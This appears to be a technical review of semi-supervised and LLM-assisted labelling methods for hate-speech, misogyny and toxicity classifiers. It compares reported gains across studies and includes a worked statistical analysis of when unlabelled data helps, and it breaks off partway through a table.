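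### Labelling the pool for a small classifier

Hakimi and colleagues directly compared human and machine labels for hostility to immigrants, using comments from their TikTok dataset. They trained some small classifiers on 3,800 human labels and others on labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, an open model. The machine labels covered either the same 3,800 comments or 24,774 comments. The test labels came from majority votes of human annotators. The table gives macro-F1 for four pretrained models, averaged over ten runs.

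| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as human labels on the same comments. When trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers beat their human-label versions by 2.4 to 4.5 points. Those labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. The team still needed people to write the guidelines and to label 1,200 comments for development and testing.

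These results are surprising, because annotators agreed with only 61 per cent of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. But annotators also often disagreed with one another, and each human training label came from a single annotator. Majority votes are more reliable. An expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the majority on 88 per cent of them.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 did best when it answered the same two questions as the annotators. When it was asked a single overall question instead, annotators confirmed only 49 per cent of its "hostile" labels. It seems to have flagged almost anything that combined immigration with a negative tone, including 62 per cent of comments about welfare and economic competition. With the two questions, it flagged 34 per cent of those comments, close to the annotators' rate.

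Every combination of model and prompt flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Adding more machine labels won't correct this consistent error, because the new labels will repeat it.

Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.90 in 2 to 14 per cent of their errors. For those trained on the larger sets of machine labels, this rose to 11 to 30 per cent with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21 to 39 per cent with labels from Qwen3.5. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to moderators would therefore miss more of the mistakes. If one of these classifiers were used as the teacher in self-training, more wrong pseudo-labels would also pass a confidence threshold.

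Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2's labels from the single-question prompt to choose which comments people would annotate, so the test set is not fully independent of the model. But they did not use Qwen3.5 to choose comments, and its larger set of labels also matched or beat human labels on three of the four classifiers.

#### Two small networks that weigh the labels

Hakimi and colleagues never mixed human and machine labels. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, combined them in a method called LG-CoTrain, which uses a few human labels to judge which machine labels to trust:

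1. A language model labels the whole pool.
2. Two small networks each train on a different half of the human labels. After every pass, each network records the probability it gives to the language model's label for each text in the pool.
3. For every text, each network's recorded probabilities have an average, c, and a standard deviation, v. The first network computes a weight of c + v, and the second computes c − v.
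4. Both networks start again from scratch and train on the machine labels. Each text counts according to the weight that the *other* network gave it, and the weights change as training goes on.
5. Each network finishes by training on its half of the human labels. The classifier averages their predictions.

A machine label gets a high weight in both networks if both consistently agree with it, and a low weight if both consistently disagree with it. When c is 0.5 and v is 0.4, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so one network learns from the doubtful text and the other barely does. This keeps the two networks from making all the same mistakes.

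Rahman and Caragea tested LG-CoTrain on film, product and business reviews, news topics and question topics, none of which involve harmful content. BERT had an average error rate of about 33 per cent when trained on the human labels alone, and 28 per cent after simply adding labels from Phi-3, a language model with 14 billion parameters. LG-CoTrain reduced the rate to 23.8 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best classical semi-supervised method and 25.0 per cent for Phi-3 itself. A model trained on another model's labels can be more accurate than that model if it learns the general pattern in the labels without reproducing all the errors.

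The true classes in those tests were equal in size. In another test, the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. LG-CoTrain still beat VerifyMatch, another method that uses machine labels, with an average error of 34.6 per cent against 36.6. The imbalance is far greater among random tweets, where harmless ones outnumber hateful ones by more than 340 to 1.

#### Fewer labels on crisis tweets

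*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on tweets about ten disasters, sorting them into eight to ten categories such as injuries, damage and requests for help. These tweets aren't harmful content either, but they are short and the classes are unequal in size. GPT-4o supplied the machine labels. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over the ten disasters, for different numbers of human labels per class.

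| Method | 5 labels | 10 labels | 25 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised-only | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| Plain self-training | 0.448 | 0.548 | 0.625 | 0.655 |
| VerifyMatch, with GPT-4o labels | 0.463 | 0.549 | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| LG-CoTrain, with GPT-4o labels | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.645 |

With five labels per class, LG-CoTrain scored 13 points higher than the best classical method, which scored 0.476. With 50 labels per class, plain self-training was slightly better and needed no language model. LG-CoTrain's score rose by less than four points across the table and ended close to GPT-4o's zero-shot score of 0.641. Training on every human label gave a score of 0.678.

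Most of the early lead came from GPT-4o's labels. When Ativo and colleagues replaced them with labels from a small teacher trained on five examples per class, co-training scored 0.396, below the supervised-only baseline. How a method uses the labels also matters, since VerifyMatch had the same GPT-4o labels as LG-CoTrain and gained much less.

GPT-4o did well on concrete categories, with an F1 of 0.885 for injured or dead people, but poorly on vague ones, with 0.526 for requests or urgent needs. "Hateful" is probably closer to the vague categories. Ativo and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, which did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a team should test several models on its own data before choosing one. They estimate that labelling the roughly 4,400 unlabelled tweets for one disaster cost $12, and that the computing time to tune and train the small model cost about $24 more.

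### Checking a small classifier's pseudo-labels

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent VLMs Guided Self-Training with PNU Loss*, used a large model as a reviewer in self-training. The small classifier is CLIP-Large, which represents pictures and text in a shared space and has 428 million parameters. The reviewer is Qwen-2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, which they left untrained. The loop works like this:

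1. CLIP trains on the human-labelled memes.
2. It classifies the pool and ranks the memes by confidence.
3. Two "agents" review the 500 most confident predictions. Both are the same large model with different prompts. One plays a strict moderator and the other a lenient user who values free expression. Each gives a verdict with reasons, reads the other's reasons and then gives a final verdict.
4. If both agents agree with CLIP, the meme receives a pseudo-label. Otherwise it goes into a "disputed" set without a label.
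5. CLIP retrains on the labelled, agreed and disputed memes. If its score on a labelled development set improves, it keeps the changes. If not, it returns to its previous state and discards the batch.

The loop repeats until the pool is empty. In one example, CLIP classified a meme as hateful, but the user agent initially classified it as not hateful. The user agent changed its classification after receiving the moderator's explanation that the meme presented the degradation of women as a compliment.

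#### What the loss does with disputed memes

Wang and colleagues use a positive-negative-unlabelled (PNU) loss, which treats the three sets of memes differently. "Positive" means hateful here, and "negative" means harmless. For γ between 0 and 1, the loss is

L = (1 − γ) × (L_labelled + L_agreed) + γ × L_disputed

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the human-labelled memes, averaged within each class:

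L_labelled = π × (average loss on hateful memes) + (1 − π) × (average loss on harmless memes)

Here π is the assumed share of hateful memes. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.5, so both classes count equally.

L_agreed is the same sum over the pseudo-labeled memes, but with soft targets. The loss is lowest when CLIP gives an agreed hateful meme a 0.67 probability of being hateful, and an agreed harmless one 0.33. This stops CLIP from becoming very confident about labels that no person has checked.

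L_disputed has two parts:

L_disputed = π × (P + P′) + max(0, D − π × (Q + Q′))

P and P′ are the average losses on the human-labelled and agreed hateful memes, respectively, with their usual targets. D is the average loss on the disputed memes if they all count as harmless. Q and Q′ are the average losses on the same two groups of hateful memes if they count as harmless too, with a soft target of 0.33 for the agreed memes.

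The second part estimates the loss on the harmless memes in the disputed set without identifying them. Suppose half of the disputed memes are hateful and D is 0.9. If known hateful memes have an average loss of 1.4 when treated as harmless, the hateful half accounts for about 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 of D. The remaining 0.2 comes from the harmless half, and training lowers it. Because this estimate can turn out negative, which a real loss never is, the maximum with 0 replaces any negative value with 0.

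This estimate assumes that the known hateful memes resemble the hateful ones in the disputed set. That seems doubtful, because the disputed set consists of memes the models disagree about. The published formula also adds Q and Q′ where the calculation above uses a single average, so it subtracts nearly twice as much. The second part may therefore often be zero, in which case the disputed memes have no effect.

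If γ is negative, the loss uses a mirror-image term that starts from the known harmless memes. If γ is 0, the disputed memes drop out altogether. Wang and colleagues compared four values with 100 labels:

| γ | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | MAMI, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 68.35 | 59.98 |
| 0 | 72.68 | 68.84 |
| 0.1 | 71.50 | 73.49 |
| 0.2 | 71.79 | 72.42 |

They chose a weight γ of 0 for Hateful Memes and 0.1 for MAMI, so the special term for disputed memes does not affect the Hateful Memes results. The scores for these values match the main results, which suggests that they chose γ on the test set. That would slightly overstate the method's performance.

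#### Results from 50 labels to all of them

The next table compares CLIP trained on the human labels alone with CLIP after the full procedure. Scores are macro-F1.

| Labels | Hateful Memes, supervised-only | Hateful Memes, with agents | Gain | MAMI, supervised-only | MAMI, with agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.76 | 71.27 | 22.5 | 56.03 | 71.40 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 59.24 | 72.68 | 13.4 | 62.18 | 73.49 | 11.3 |
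| 250 | 69.67 | 72.97 | 3.3 | 64.67 | 74.79 | 10.1 |
| All | 75.02 | – | – | 71.06 | – | – |

The 22.5-point gain is over a very weak baseline. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, fine-tuned on the same 50 labels, scored 39.1 on this Hateful Memes test set, the same score as calling every meme harmless.

On MAMI, using the agents with only 50 labels beat the fully supervised score of 71.06. That would be surprising for ordinary self-training, but the large model contributes knowledge that isn't in MAMI's labels. Annotation errors may also have lowered the fully supervised score. Wang and colleagues cite them to explain why the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 76.06 on MAMI with 100 labels but only 70.20 with all of them.

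#### How much did the agents add?

CLIP would have gained something from training on its own pseudo-labels, even without a reviewer. Wang and colleagues measured this gain with 100 labels, and also tried using the large model's labels without CLIP's. Their tests included two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for positive or negative sentiment, which is unrelated to harmful content.

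| | Supervised-only | CLIP's own pseudo-labels | Large model's labels only | Labels both agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 59.24 | 70.00 | 65.22 | 72.68 |
| MAMI | 62.18 | 67.03 | 67.42 | 73.49 |
| Offensive tweets | 85.30 | 86.48 | 81.06 | 86.69 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 64.22 | 73.05 | 75.57 | 77.11 |

On Hateful Memes, CLIP's pseudo-labels accounted for 10.8 points of the 13.4-point gain, and the agents added 2.7. On MAMI, CLIP's pseudo-labels added 4.9 points and the agents added 6.5. Most of the agents' 6.5 points seem to depend on the disputed memes, since setting γ to 0 gave a score only 1.8 points above the one from CLIP's pseudo-labels alone. On offensive tweets, the agents added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

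On all four datasets, keeping only the large model's labels that CLIP agreed with worked better than using the large model's labels alone. On offensive tweets, the large model's labels alone left CLIP 4 points below the supervised-only baseline. The large model may have applied a different standard of offensiveness from the annotators. Requiring CLIP to agree removes many of the tweets where the two standards differ, because CLIP was trained on the annotators' labels.

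#### The reviewer beat the student

The large model could have classified the memes itself. With no training and a plain zero-shot prompt, it scored 74.46 on Hateful Memes and 79.17 on MAMI. CLIP scored 72.68 and 73.49 after the full procedure with 100 labels, and with 250 labels it still scored lower than the large model. At 100 labels, the difference on Hateful Memes is small for a test set of about 900 memes, but the difference on MAMI is nearly six points. The moderator and user prompts raised the large model's MAMI score to 81.64. Adding a few labelled examples to the plain prompt lowered its scores to 71.09 on Hateful Memes and 75.08 on MAMI.

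The student's advantage is therefore that it is cheaper to run. CLIP has about 168 times fewer parameters than the large model, and the two-agent prompt needs four answers for every meme. Under Wang and colleagues' procedure, the large model reviews a pool of 7,000 or 8,000 memes once, and CLIP then classifies all later memes. That makes sense for a platform with millions of memes a day. A team with only a few thousand to classify would probably do better to use the large model directly.

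A middle option is to fine-tune the large model itself. With 100 labels, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 70.41 on Hateful Memes, 2.3 points behind the CLIP student, and 76.06 on MAMI, 2.6 points ahead of it. Qwen needed no pseudo-labels, but it is about 16 times larger than CLIP.

### Training the large model on its own answers

A large model can also be the student. Kmainasi and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on labelled memes, then continued with 2,000 unlabelled memes on which its answers varied between attempts. The model produced 16 answers for each meme, and training rewarded those that matched the majority. This is a form of self-training in which one model supplies all the votes.

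On Hateful Memes, macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.79. The model labelled fewer memes as hateful, so it caught 64.4 per cent of the hateful ones, down from 72.9, but correctly classified 92.2 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 87.5. On Arabic memes labelled for propaganda, which is a different task from detecting hate, macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612. Both results come from a single run, and the Arabic gain was only just statistically significant.

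Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to the source of the unlabelled memes. The Arabic ones came from the same kinds of social media pages as the labelled set, whereas the English ones came from MAMI and two other collections built for different tasks. The number of classes may also matter. With only two classes, if the model leans slightly towards "harmless", that label can win nearly every vote, and each round of rewards then strengthens the lean. A one-sided vote is less likely in the Arabic task because it has four classes.

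## How large are the gains at 5, 10 and 30 per cent labels?

The gain from unlabelled data depends partly on how many labels a team already has. In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested SemiMemes on both MAMI and Hateful Memes with 5, 10 and 30 per cent of the training memes labelled.

### How SemiMemes learns from unlabelled memes

SemiMemes starts from CLIP, which turns each meme into two vectors of 768 numbers, one for the picture and one for the caption. Training then has two stages:

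1. On the unlabelled memes alone, one small network learns to predict the caption's vector from the picture's vector, and a second network learns the reverse. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted numbers and the real ones.
2. Pham and colleagues keep the first half of each network, called the encoder, and freeze its weights. The encoders turn a labelled meme's two CLIP vectors into two new ones. A classifier takes in all four vectors, shrinks each to 256 numbers, joins them together and predicts the label.

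Suppose many unlabelled memes combine a picture of a woman at a stove with a caption about sandwiches. To predict the caption, the first encoder must detect what those pictures have in common. A label on one of the memes can then affect the classifier's scores for the others. The classifier also keeps the original CLIP vectors, because the encoders learned a different task, so their output alone would be a weak basis for classification.

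SemiMemes uses labels to train only its classifier, which has about 0.8 million of the model's 3.1 million trainable weights, judging by the layer sizes. The first stage trains the rest without labels.

### Test scores on MAMI

On MAMI, the task was to identify the four types of misogyny. Pham and colleagues compared SemiMemes with two other models that use CLIP. CMML-CLIP also learns from the unlabelled memes by encouraging its picture-based and caption-based predictions to agree without becoming identical. TIB-VA, which won this part of the MAMI competition in 2022, learns only from labelled memes.

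The table gives weighted F1 on the 1,000 test memes. The label counts are correct if the ratios apply to the 8,000 memes left after the validation set is removed.

| | 5 per cent (400 labels) | 10 per cent (800 labels) | 30 per cent (2,400 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiMemes | 0.6782 | 0.7113 | 0.7413 |
| CMML-CLIP | 0.6438 | 0.6878 | 0.7242 |
| TIB-VA | 0.6392 | 0.6886 | 0.7104 |
| Lead over CMML-CLIP | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
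| Lead over TIB-VA | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.031 |

(The text of the paper gives SemiMemes a test score of 0.693 with 5 per cent of labels, but that is its validation score.)

SemiMemes beat both CMML-CLIP and TIB-VA at every label ratio, but the experiment is poor evidence that its advantage shrinks as labels are added. Its lead over CMML-CLIP halves as the labels increase from 5 to 30 per cent, while its lead over TIB-VA falls and then rises. On the 2,000 validation memes, however, its lead over TIB-VA grows at every step, from 0.013 to 0.027 to 0.043, and its lead over CMML-CLIP falls from 0.015 to 0.009 and then rises to 0.021.

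CMML-CLIP had access to the same unlabelled memes as SemiMemes, yet it scored within 0.005 of TIB-VA at 5 and 10 per cent labels, so access to those memes evidently wasn't enough to produce a gain.

### Test scores on Hateful Memes

On Hateful Memes, the baseline was Hate-CLIPper, a supervised model that had the best published result on the dataset at the time. The metric is AUROC on 1,000 test memes.

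| | 5 per cent (425 labels) | 10 per cent (850 labels) | 30 per cent (2,550 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiMemes | 0.7011 | 0.7281 | 0.7765 |
| Hate-CLIPper | 0.6973 | 0.7196 | 0.7731 |
| Lead | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

These leads are too small to be strong evidence of a real difference. If the two classes are about equal in size, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.70 on 1,000 memes is about 0.016. The error in a difference between two models on the same memes is usually smaller, but a lead of 0.004 could still easily be due to chance. SemiMemes did better on the 500 development memes, where it led by 0.025, 0.023 and 0.037.

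More labels helped far more than the choice of model. Going from 5 to 30 per cent labels raised SemiMemes' score by 0.075. Hate-CLIPper originally scored 0.858 when trained on the full dataset, above the human score of 0.826. The practical advantage of SemiMemes here is that it is smaller than Hate-CLIPper, which has 1.5 billion trainable weights.

The first stage may have helped less on Hateful Memes because Kiela and colleagues paired the same caption with different pictures. A network that learns which captions usually go with which pictures gets little help from such pairs.

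### How much of the lead comes from the unlabelled memes?

SemiMemes has a different architecture from the models it is compared with, so any advantage could come from the unlabelled memes or from a classifier that suits small datasets. Training the second-stage classifier on the original CLIP vectors alone, without the first stage, would test this, but Pham and colleagues don't report that supervised-only baseline.

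Pham and colleagues trained all the models for 200 passes through the data and tested the final versions. With 1.5 billion weights and 425 labelled memes, Hate-CLIPper had plenty of opportunity to overfit. A small classifier trained without unlabelled memes might have beaten it.

They also report one score for each setting, with no measure of how much it varies between random choices of labelled memes. With 400 labels, that variation could account for much of a three-point lead.

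The unlabelled pool shrinks as the labelled set grows. On MAMI, it falls from 7,600 memes at 5 per cent labels to 5,600 at 30 per cent, so any change in the gain reflects both more labels and fewer unlabelled memes. In their label propagation experiment, D'Sa and colleagues kept the unlabelled tweets fixed and varied only the labels. The gain shrank as the labelled set grew, and with their full labelled set the method was about level with the baseline.

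### Reading a gain as labels saved

A gain of 0.02 in F1 is often easier to judge by how many more labels the supervised model would need to reach the same score. On MAMI, SemiMemes scored 0.7113 with 10 per cent of the labels, and TIB-VA scored 0.7104 with 30 per cent. By this measure, SemiMemes saved about 1,600 labels.

The other label savings are estimated by interpolating between measured points. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the label count, so each doubling adds a similar amount. TIB-VA gained 0.0494 when its labels doubled from 400 to 800. At 400 labels, SemiMemes scored 0.0390 higher than TIB-VA, which is 79 per cent of that gain, so TIB-VA would need about 400 × 2^0.79, or 690, labels to match that score. The table applies the same calculation to each competing model.

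| SemiMemes' labels | Rival | Labels the rival would need | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI, 400 | TIB-VA | 690 | 290 |
| MAMI, 400 | CMML-CLIP | 690 | 290 |
| MAMI, 800 | TIB-VA | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| MAMI, 800 | CMML-CLIP | 1,630 | 830 |
| Hateful Memes, 425 | Hate-CLIPper | 480 | 50 |
| Hateful Memes, 850 | Hate-CLIPper | 1,010 | 160 |

With 800 labels on MAMI, SemiMemes led both baselines by almost the same amount, but it saved twice as many labels relative to TIB-VA as it did relative to the other baseline. This is because TIB-VA improved slowly between 800 and 2,400 labels. When a baseline has nearly stopped improving, it needs many more labels to close even a tiny gap.

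Dinută and colleagues' work on harmful requests to chatbots is an extreme case. With 200 labels, the best semi-supervised method matched what the baseline would reach with roughly 770. With 2,000 labels, the same calculation gives about 23,000. But the researchers also tried 20,000 labels early in the project and saw no significant improvement, so they concluded that their model levels off at around 2,000. The 23,000 figure is therefore due more to the flat baseline than to the unlabelled data.

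Richardson and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Leite and colleagues, make the largest claim of this kind for hate speech. They classified tweets about Covid-19 using an SVM whose only input was which words each tweet contained. Self-training with 20 per cent of the training data was 1.55 points more accurate than ordinary training with 80 per cent. Taken at face value, this means the unlabelled tweets more than made up for the loss of three quarters of the labels.

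That is surprising, because pseudo-labels from a weak teacher should usually be worse than the human labels they replace. The use of accuracy as the metric may partly explain the result. If hateful tweets are rare, a classifier can raise its accuracy by flagging fewer tweets, even if it misses more of the hateful ones. Macro-F1 would be a better test of the claim.

### Turkish posts with 33 to 133 labels

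An experiment on Turkish text includes the baseline that SemiMemes lacks. Kesgin and Amasyali (2024), in *Investigating Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Text Datasets*, used 1,000 posts labelled as hateful or not. They trained on two thirds of the posts at a time and hid 95, 90 or 80 per cent of the labels, which left about 33, 67 or 133 labelled posts. The classifier was a small network fed with vectors from a Turkish version of BERT.

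Their most successful method was a variant of tri-training, in which three networks label posts for one another. If two of them agree on the label for an unlabelled post, the third trains on it with that label. The variant, "tri-training with disagreement", does this only if the third network predicted a different label, which skips posts it would learn little from. The table gives accuracy, averaged over 15 runs.

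| | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised-only | 72.70 | 73.98 | 76.21 |
| Self-training, threshold 0.90 | 71.49 | 72.94 | 75.98 |
| Co-training | 72.79 | 74.53 | 76.62 |
| Tri-training | 71.81 | 73.09 | 76.38 |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 73.55 | 74.89 | 76.36 |
| Fully supervised | 78.96 | 78.96 | 78.96 |

Tri-training with disagreement gained 0.85, 0.91 and 0.15 points. Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of unlabelled posts, because the method combines the votes of three networks while the baseline is a single network, and voting can raise accuracy by itself. Each of the first two gains is equivalent to labelling about 20 more posts, which one annotator could probably do in an hour.

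Plain self-training lost accuracy at every ratio when Kesgin and Amasyali continued training the same network after each round, as they normally did. When they started with a fresh network each time, self-training at 10 per cent labels rose from 72.94 to 74.49, just above the baseline. A version that accepted the 100 posts with the most confident predictions per round reached 75.19, higher than every method in the table at that ratio. So the small differences between methods may depend on how each was trained.

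The same methods did better on an easier task, sorting news articles into five topics. Tri-training with disagreement gained 3.8, 3.1 and 0.9 points at 5, 10 and 30 per cent labels. News topics probably fit the cluster assumption better than hate speech does, since articles about sport share a vocabulary that articles about the economy lack.

### Brazilian tweets, where the score stays flat

Ricarte Neto, Anchiêta and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Contextual Word Embeddings in Semi-Supervised Learning for Toxic Comment Detection*, tested label ratios of 10, 20 and 30 per cent on 21,000 Brazilian tweets, 44 per cent of them toxic. They spread labels through a graph, using the weighted-average rule described earlier for label propagation. The graph joins tweets to the words they contain, so labels pass between tweets only through shared words. A separate classifier then classifies each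 tweet from its scores in the graph.

The best combination had a macro-F1 of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76 with 5, 10 and 30 per cent of the labels, respectively. Earlier work on the same tweets had reached 0.76 by fine-tuning a Portuguese BERT on all the training labels. At first sight, then, using 10 per cent of the labels worked about as well as using all of them.

But the experiment has no supervised-only baseline at 10, 20 or 30 per cent, so it can't separate the benefit of the graph from the ease of the task. Ricarte Neto and colleagues also apply the label ratio only to the step that spreads labels through the graph. Their description doesn't make clear whether the final classifier trained on more of the labels. If it did, one would expect a flat score.

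Results for the rarer kinds of toxicity did depend on the share of labels used. The dataset contains only 138 racist and 151 xenophobic tweets, so a 10 per cent sample would include about 14 or 15 of each. Ricarte Neto and colleagues found that the method missed some rare categories entirely with 10 or 20 per cent of the labels, and they used 30 per cent for this task. F1 was then 0.32 for racism and 0.33 for xenophobia, compared with zero on both for the earlier supervised models.

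### Gains by label count and label ratio

The next table lists results on harmful content, ordered by the smallest label count in each row. Gains are in points (hundredths of an F1 score or AUROC) over a model trained only on the labelled posts. Where a study tested several methods, the row shows the strongest one or a range. The D'Sa rows come from the 2022 thesis, which tested smaller labelled sets of Davidson tweets than the 2020 paper did.

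| Study and data | Label count | Label ratio (per cent) | Gain (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesgin and Amasyali, Turkish posts | 33; 67; 133 | 5; 10; 20 | 0.9; 0.9; 0.2 | Accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, Hateful Memes | 50; 100; 250 | 0.7; 1.4; 3.5 | 22.5; 13.4; 3.3 | Macro-F1 |
| Wang and colleagues, MAMI | 50; 100; 250 | 0.6; 1.3; 3.1 | 15.4; 11.3; 10.1 | Macro-F1 |
| D'Sa's thesis, Davidson tweets | 150; 600 | 1; 4 | 15.3; 13.8 | Macro-F1 |
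| Dinută and colleagues, chatbot requests | 200; 2,000 | 0.3; 2.6 | 4.7; 2.8 | F1, harmful class |
| Pham and colleagues, MAMI | 400; 800; 2,400 | 5; 10; 30 | 3.9; 2.3; 3.1 | Weighted F1 |
| Pham and colleagues, Hateful Memes | 425; 850; 2,550 | 5; 10; 30 | 0.4; 0.9; 0.3 | AUROC |
| Alsafari and Sadaoui, Arabic tweets | 934; 2,334; 4,669 | 10; 25; 50 | 7.9; 4.2; 0.7 | Macro-F1 |
| D'Sa's thesis, Founta tweets | about 1,000 | 2 | 3.6 | Macro-F1 |
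| Leite and colleagues, ConvAbuse | 2,501 | 100 | 0.2 to 1.1 | Macro-F1 |
| Nicola and colleagues, Romanian comments (FixMatch) | 9,945 | 100 | −2.3 to 0.2 | Macro-F1 |
| Leite and colleagues, OLID | 13,240 | 100 | 0.6 to 1.5 | Macro-F1 |

The SemiMemes rows are the least reliable estimates of what unlabelled data adds, because they compare SemiMemes with a different model, either TIB-VA or Hate-CLIPper. The gains in the rows from Wang and colleagues include the effect of using a large vision-language model.

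The label ratio alone does not predict the gain well. At 10 per cent labels, the gains range from 0.9 to 7.9 points. The ratio also depends on the size of the dataset. For example, 2,000 labels are 2.6 per cent of the 77,013 requests that Dinută and colleagues used for training, but 25 per cent of the 8,000 MAMI memes available to Pham and colleagues.

Published ratios can also have different denominators. In the 2020 paper, D'Sa and colleagues plotted results for 10 to 100 per cent of a labelled set that was itself only a fifth of the training data. Their "10 per cent" is therefore 2 per cent of all the training tweets, which is the measure used here.

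Label count is a better guide, but it doesn't explain everything. Kesgin and Amasyali had the fewest labels but some of the smallest gains. One likely reason is that, with 67 labels, they had only about 600 unlabelled posts, whereas Alsafari and Sadaoui had five million unlabelled tweets. In an experiment that hides labels, a ratio of 10 per cent makes the unlabelled pool only nine times the size of the labelled set. A platform's real pool may be thousands of times larger, though its posts will resemble the labelled ones less closely.

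The strength of the baseline also matters. Every gain above 10 points in the table is over a baseline with a macro-F1 below 65. Some of those baselines had barely learned the task, so their scores are still modest after a large gain.

Dividing the gain by the gap between the baseline and the fully supervised ceiling partly corrects for this. On Hateful Memes, Wang and colleagues closed 86 per cent of that gap with 50 labels, 85 per cent with 100 and 62 per cent with 250. Kesgin and Amasyali closed 14, 18 and 5 per cent. For Dinută and colleagues, the share rose from 39 per cent with 200 labels to 67 per cent with 2,000, even though the gain itself fell from 4.7 points to 2.8.

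## Why do the gains shrink as labelled data grows?

In most of these experiments, including Alsafari and Sadaoui's on Arabic tweets, the gain fell as the number of labels rose. The main reason is that a large labelled set contains most of what a model could have learned from the unlabelled pool.

If the cluster assumption holds, unlabelled posts help a model find the gap between the two groups of posts, where the boundary should run. But they can't show which group is misogynous, because the pool would look the same if the two labels were swapped. The model needs labels to learn that, but very few. Further labels mostly help place the boundary more exactly, which the pool can also do, so the pool adds less as the number of labels grows.

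### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a model gives each post a single numerical score. The scores in each class are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of −1 for harmless posts and +1 for hateful posts, and the two classes are equally common. The best boundary is 0, but 15.9 per cent of posts still fall on the wrong side because the classes overlap.

A team that doesn't know the two means can estimate the boundary from n labelled posts, half from each class:

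1. It averages the numbers in each class. Each average covers n/2 posts, so its variance is 2/n.
2. It puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The variance of the midpoint is ¼ × (2/n + 2/n) = 1/n.
3. If the boundary lands at b, the error rate is E(b) = ½ × [Φ(b − 1) + Φ(−b − 1)], where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.
4. This function is flat at its minimum, b = 0, so small misses cost little. Near 0, the excess error is about ½ × φ(1) × b², or 0.12b². Here φ(1) = 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.
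5. The average value of b² is the variance, 1/n, so the expected excess error is about 0.12/n.

The excess error is 1.2 percentage points with 10 labels and 0.12 with 100. An unlimited pool of unlabelled data would reveal the boundary exactly, but it could reduce the error by no more than this excess.

The team still needs labels to decide which side is hateful. If it picks the side where the labelled hateful posts have the higher average, it is wrong with probability Φ(−√n), where n is the number of labels. That is 2.3 per cent with 4 labels and 0.08 per cent with 10.

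### Why more dimensions enlarge the gain

Real classifiers use many numbers per post, such as the 768 in each CLIP vector, so the team has to estimate the direction of the boundary as well as its position. If the means are still 2 apart and every number has independent noise with variance 1, each extra dimension adds about another 0.12/n. The total excess is therefore about 0.12 × d/n, where d is the number of dimensions, as long as n is much larger than d. The table uses a fuller approximation that also works when n is small.

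| Labels | Largest possible gain, 1 dimension (points) | Largest possible gain, 768 dimensions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Going from 10 to 100 labels removes 90 per cent of the possible gain from semi-supervised learning in one dimension, but only about 30 per cent in 768 dimensions.

The last column probably exaggerates the room for improvement in a pretrained model, where a few directions may carry most of the useful information. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested FixMatch, FlexMatch and two other semi-supervised methods on six image datasets, with 1 to 80 labels per class. They started from the pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2. Fine-tuning on the labels alone often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods, so the unlabelled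 images often added little, even with very few labels.

### How many unlabelled posts replace one label?

Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, proved two results about how much an unlabelled post contributes compared with a labelled one. One result assumes the learner knows the distribution of each class and lacks only the share of posts in each. The relative value of an unlabelled post is then its Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an estimate, divided by that of a labelled post. In the worked example, this ratio is about 0.55, so two unlabelled posts are slightly more informative than one labelled post.

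In the other case, the learner knows the two distributions but not which belongs to which class. Labels are then necessary and exponentially more valuable than unlabelled samples. This fits the worked example, where the chance of assigning the classes to the wrong sides falls roughly exponentially with the number of labels.

A moderation team would not know the distributions in advance. McLachlan and Ahfock (2020), in *Estimation of Classification Rules from Partially Classified Data*, give figures for a learner that has to estimate the means, the variance and the class shares. Their efficiencies convert into the number of unlabelled posts that match one labelled post:

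| Distance between the means | Lowest possible error, equal classes | Unlabelled posts per label, equal classes | Unlabelled posts per label, one class at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
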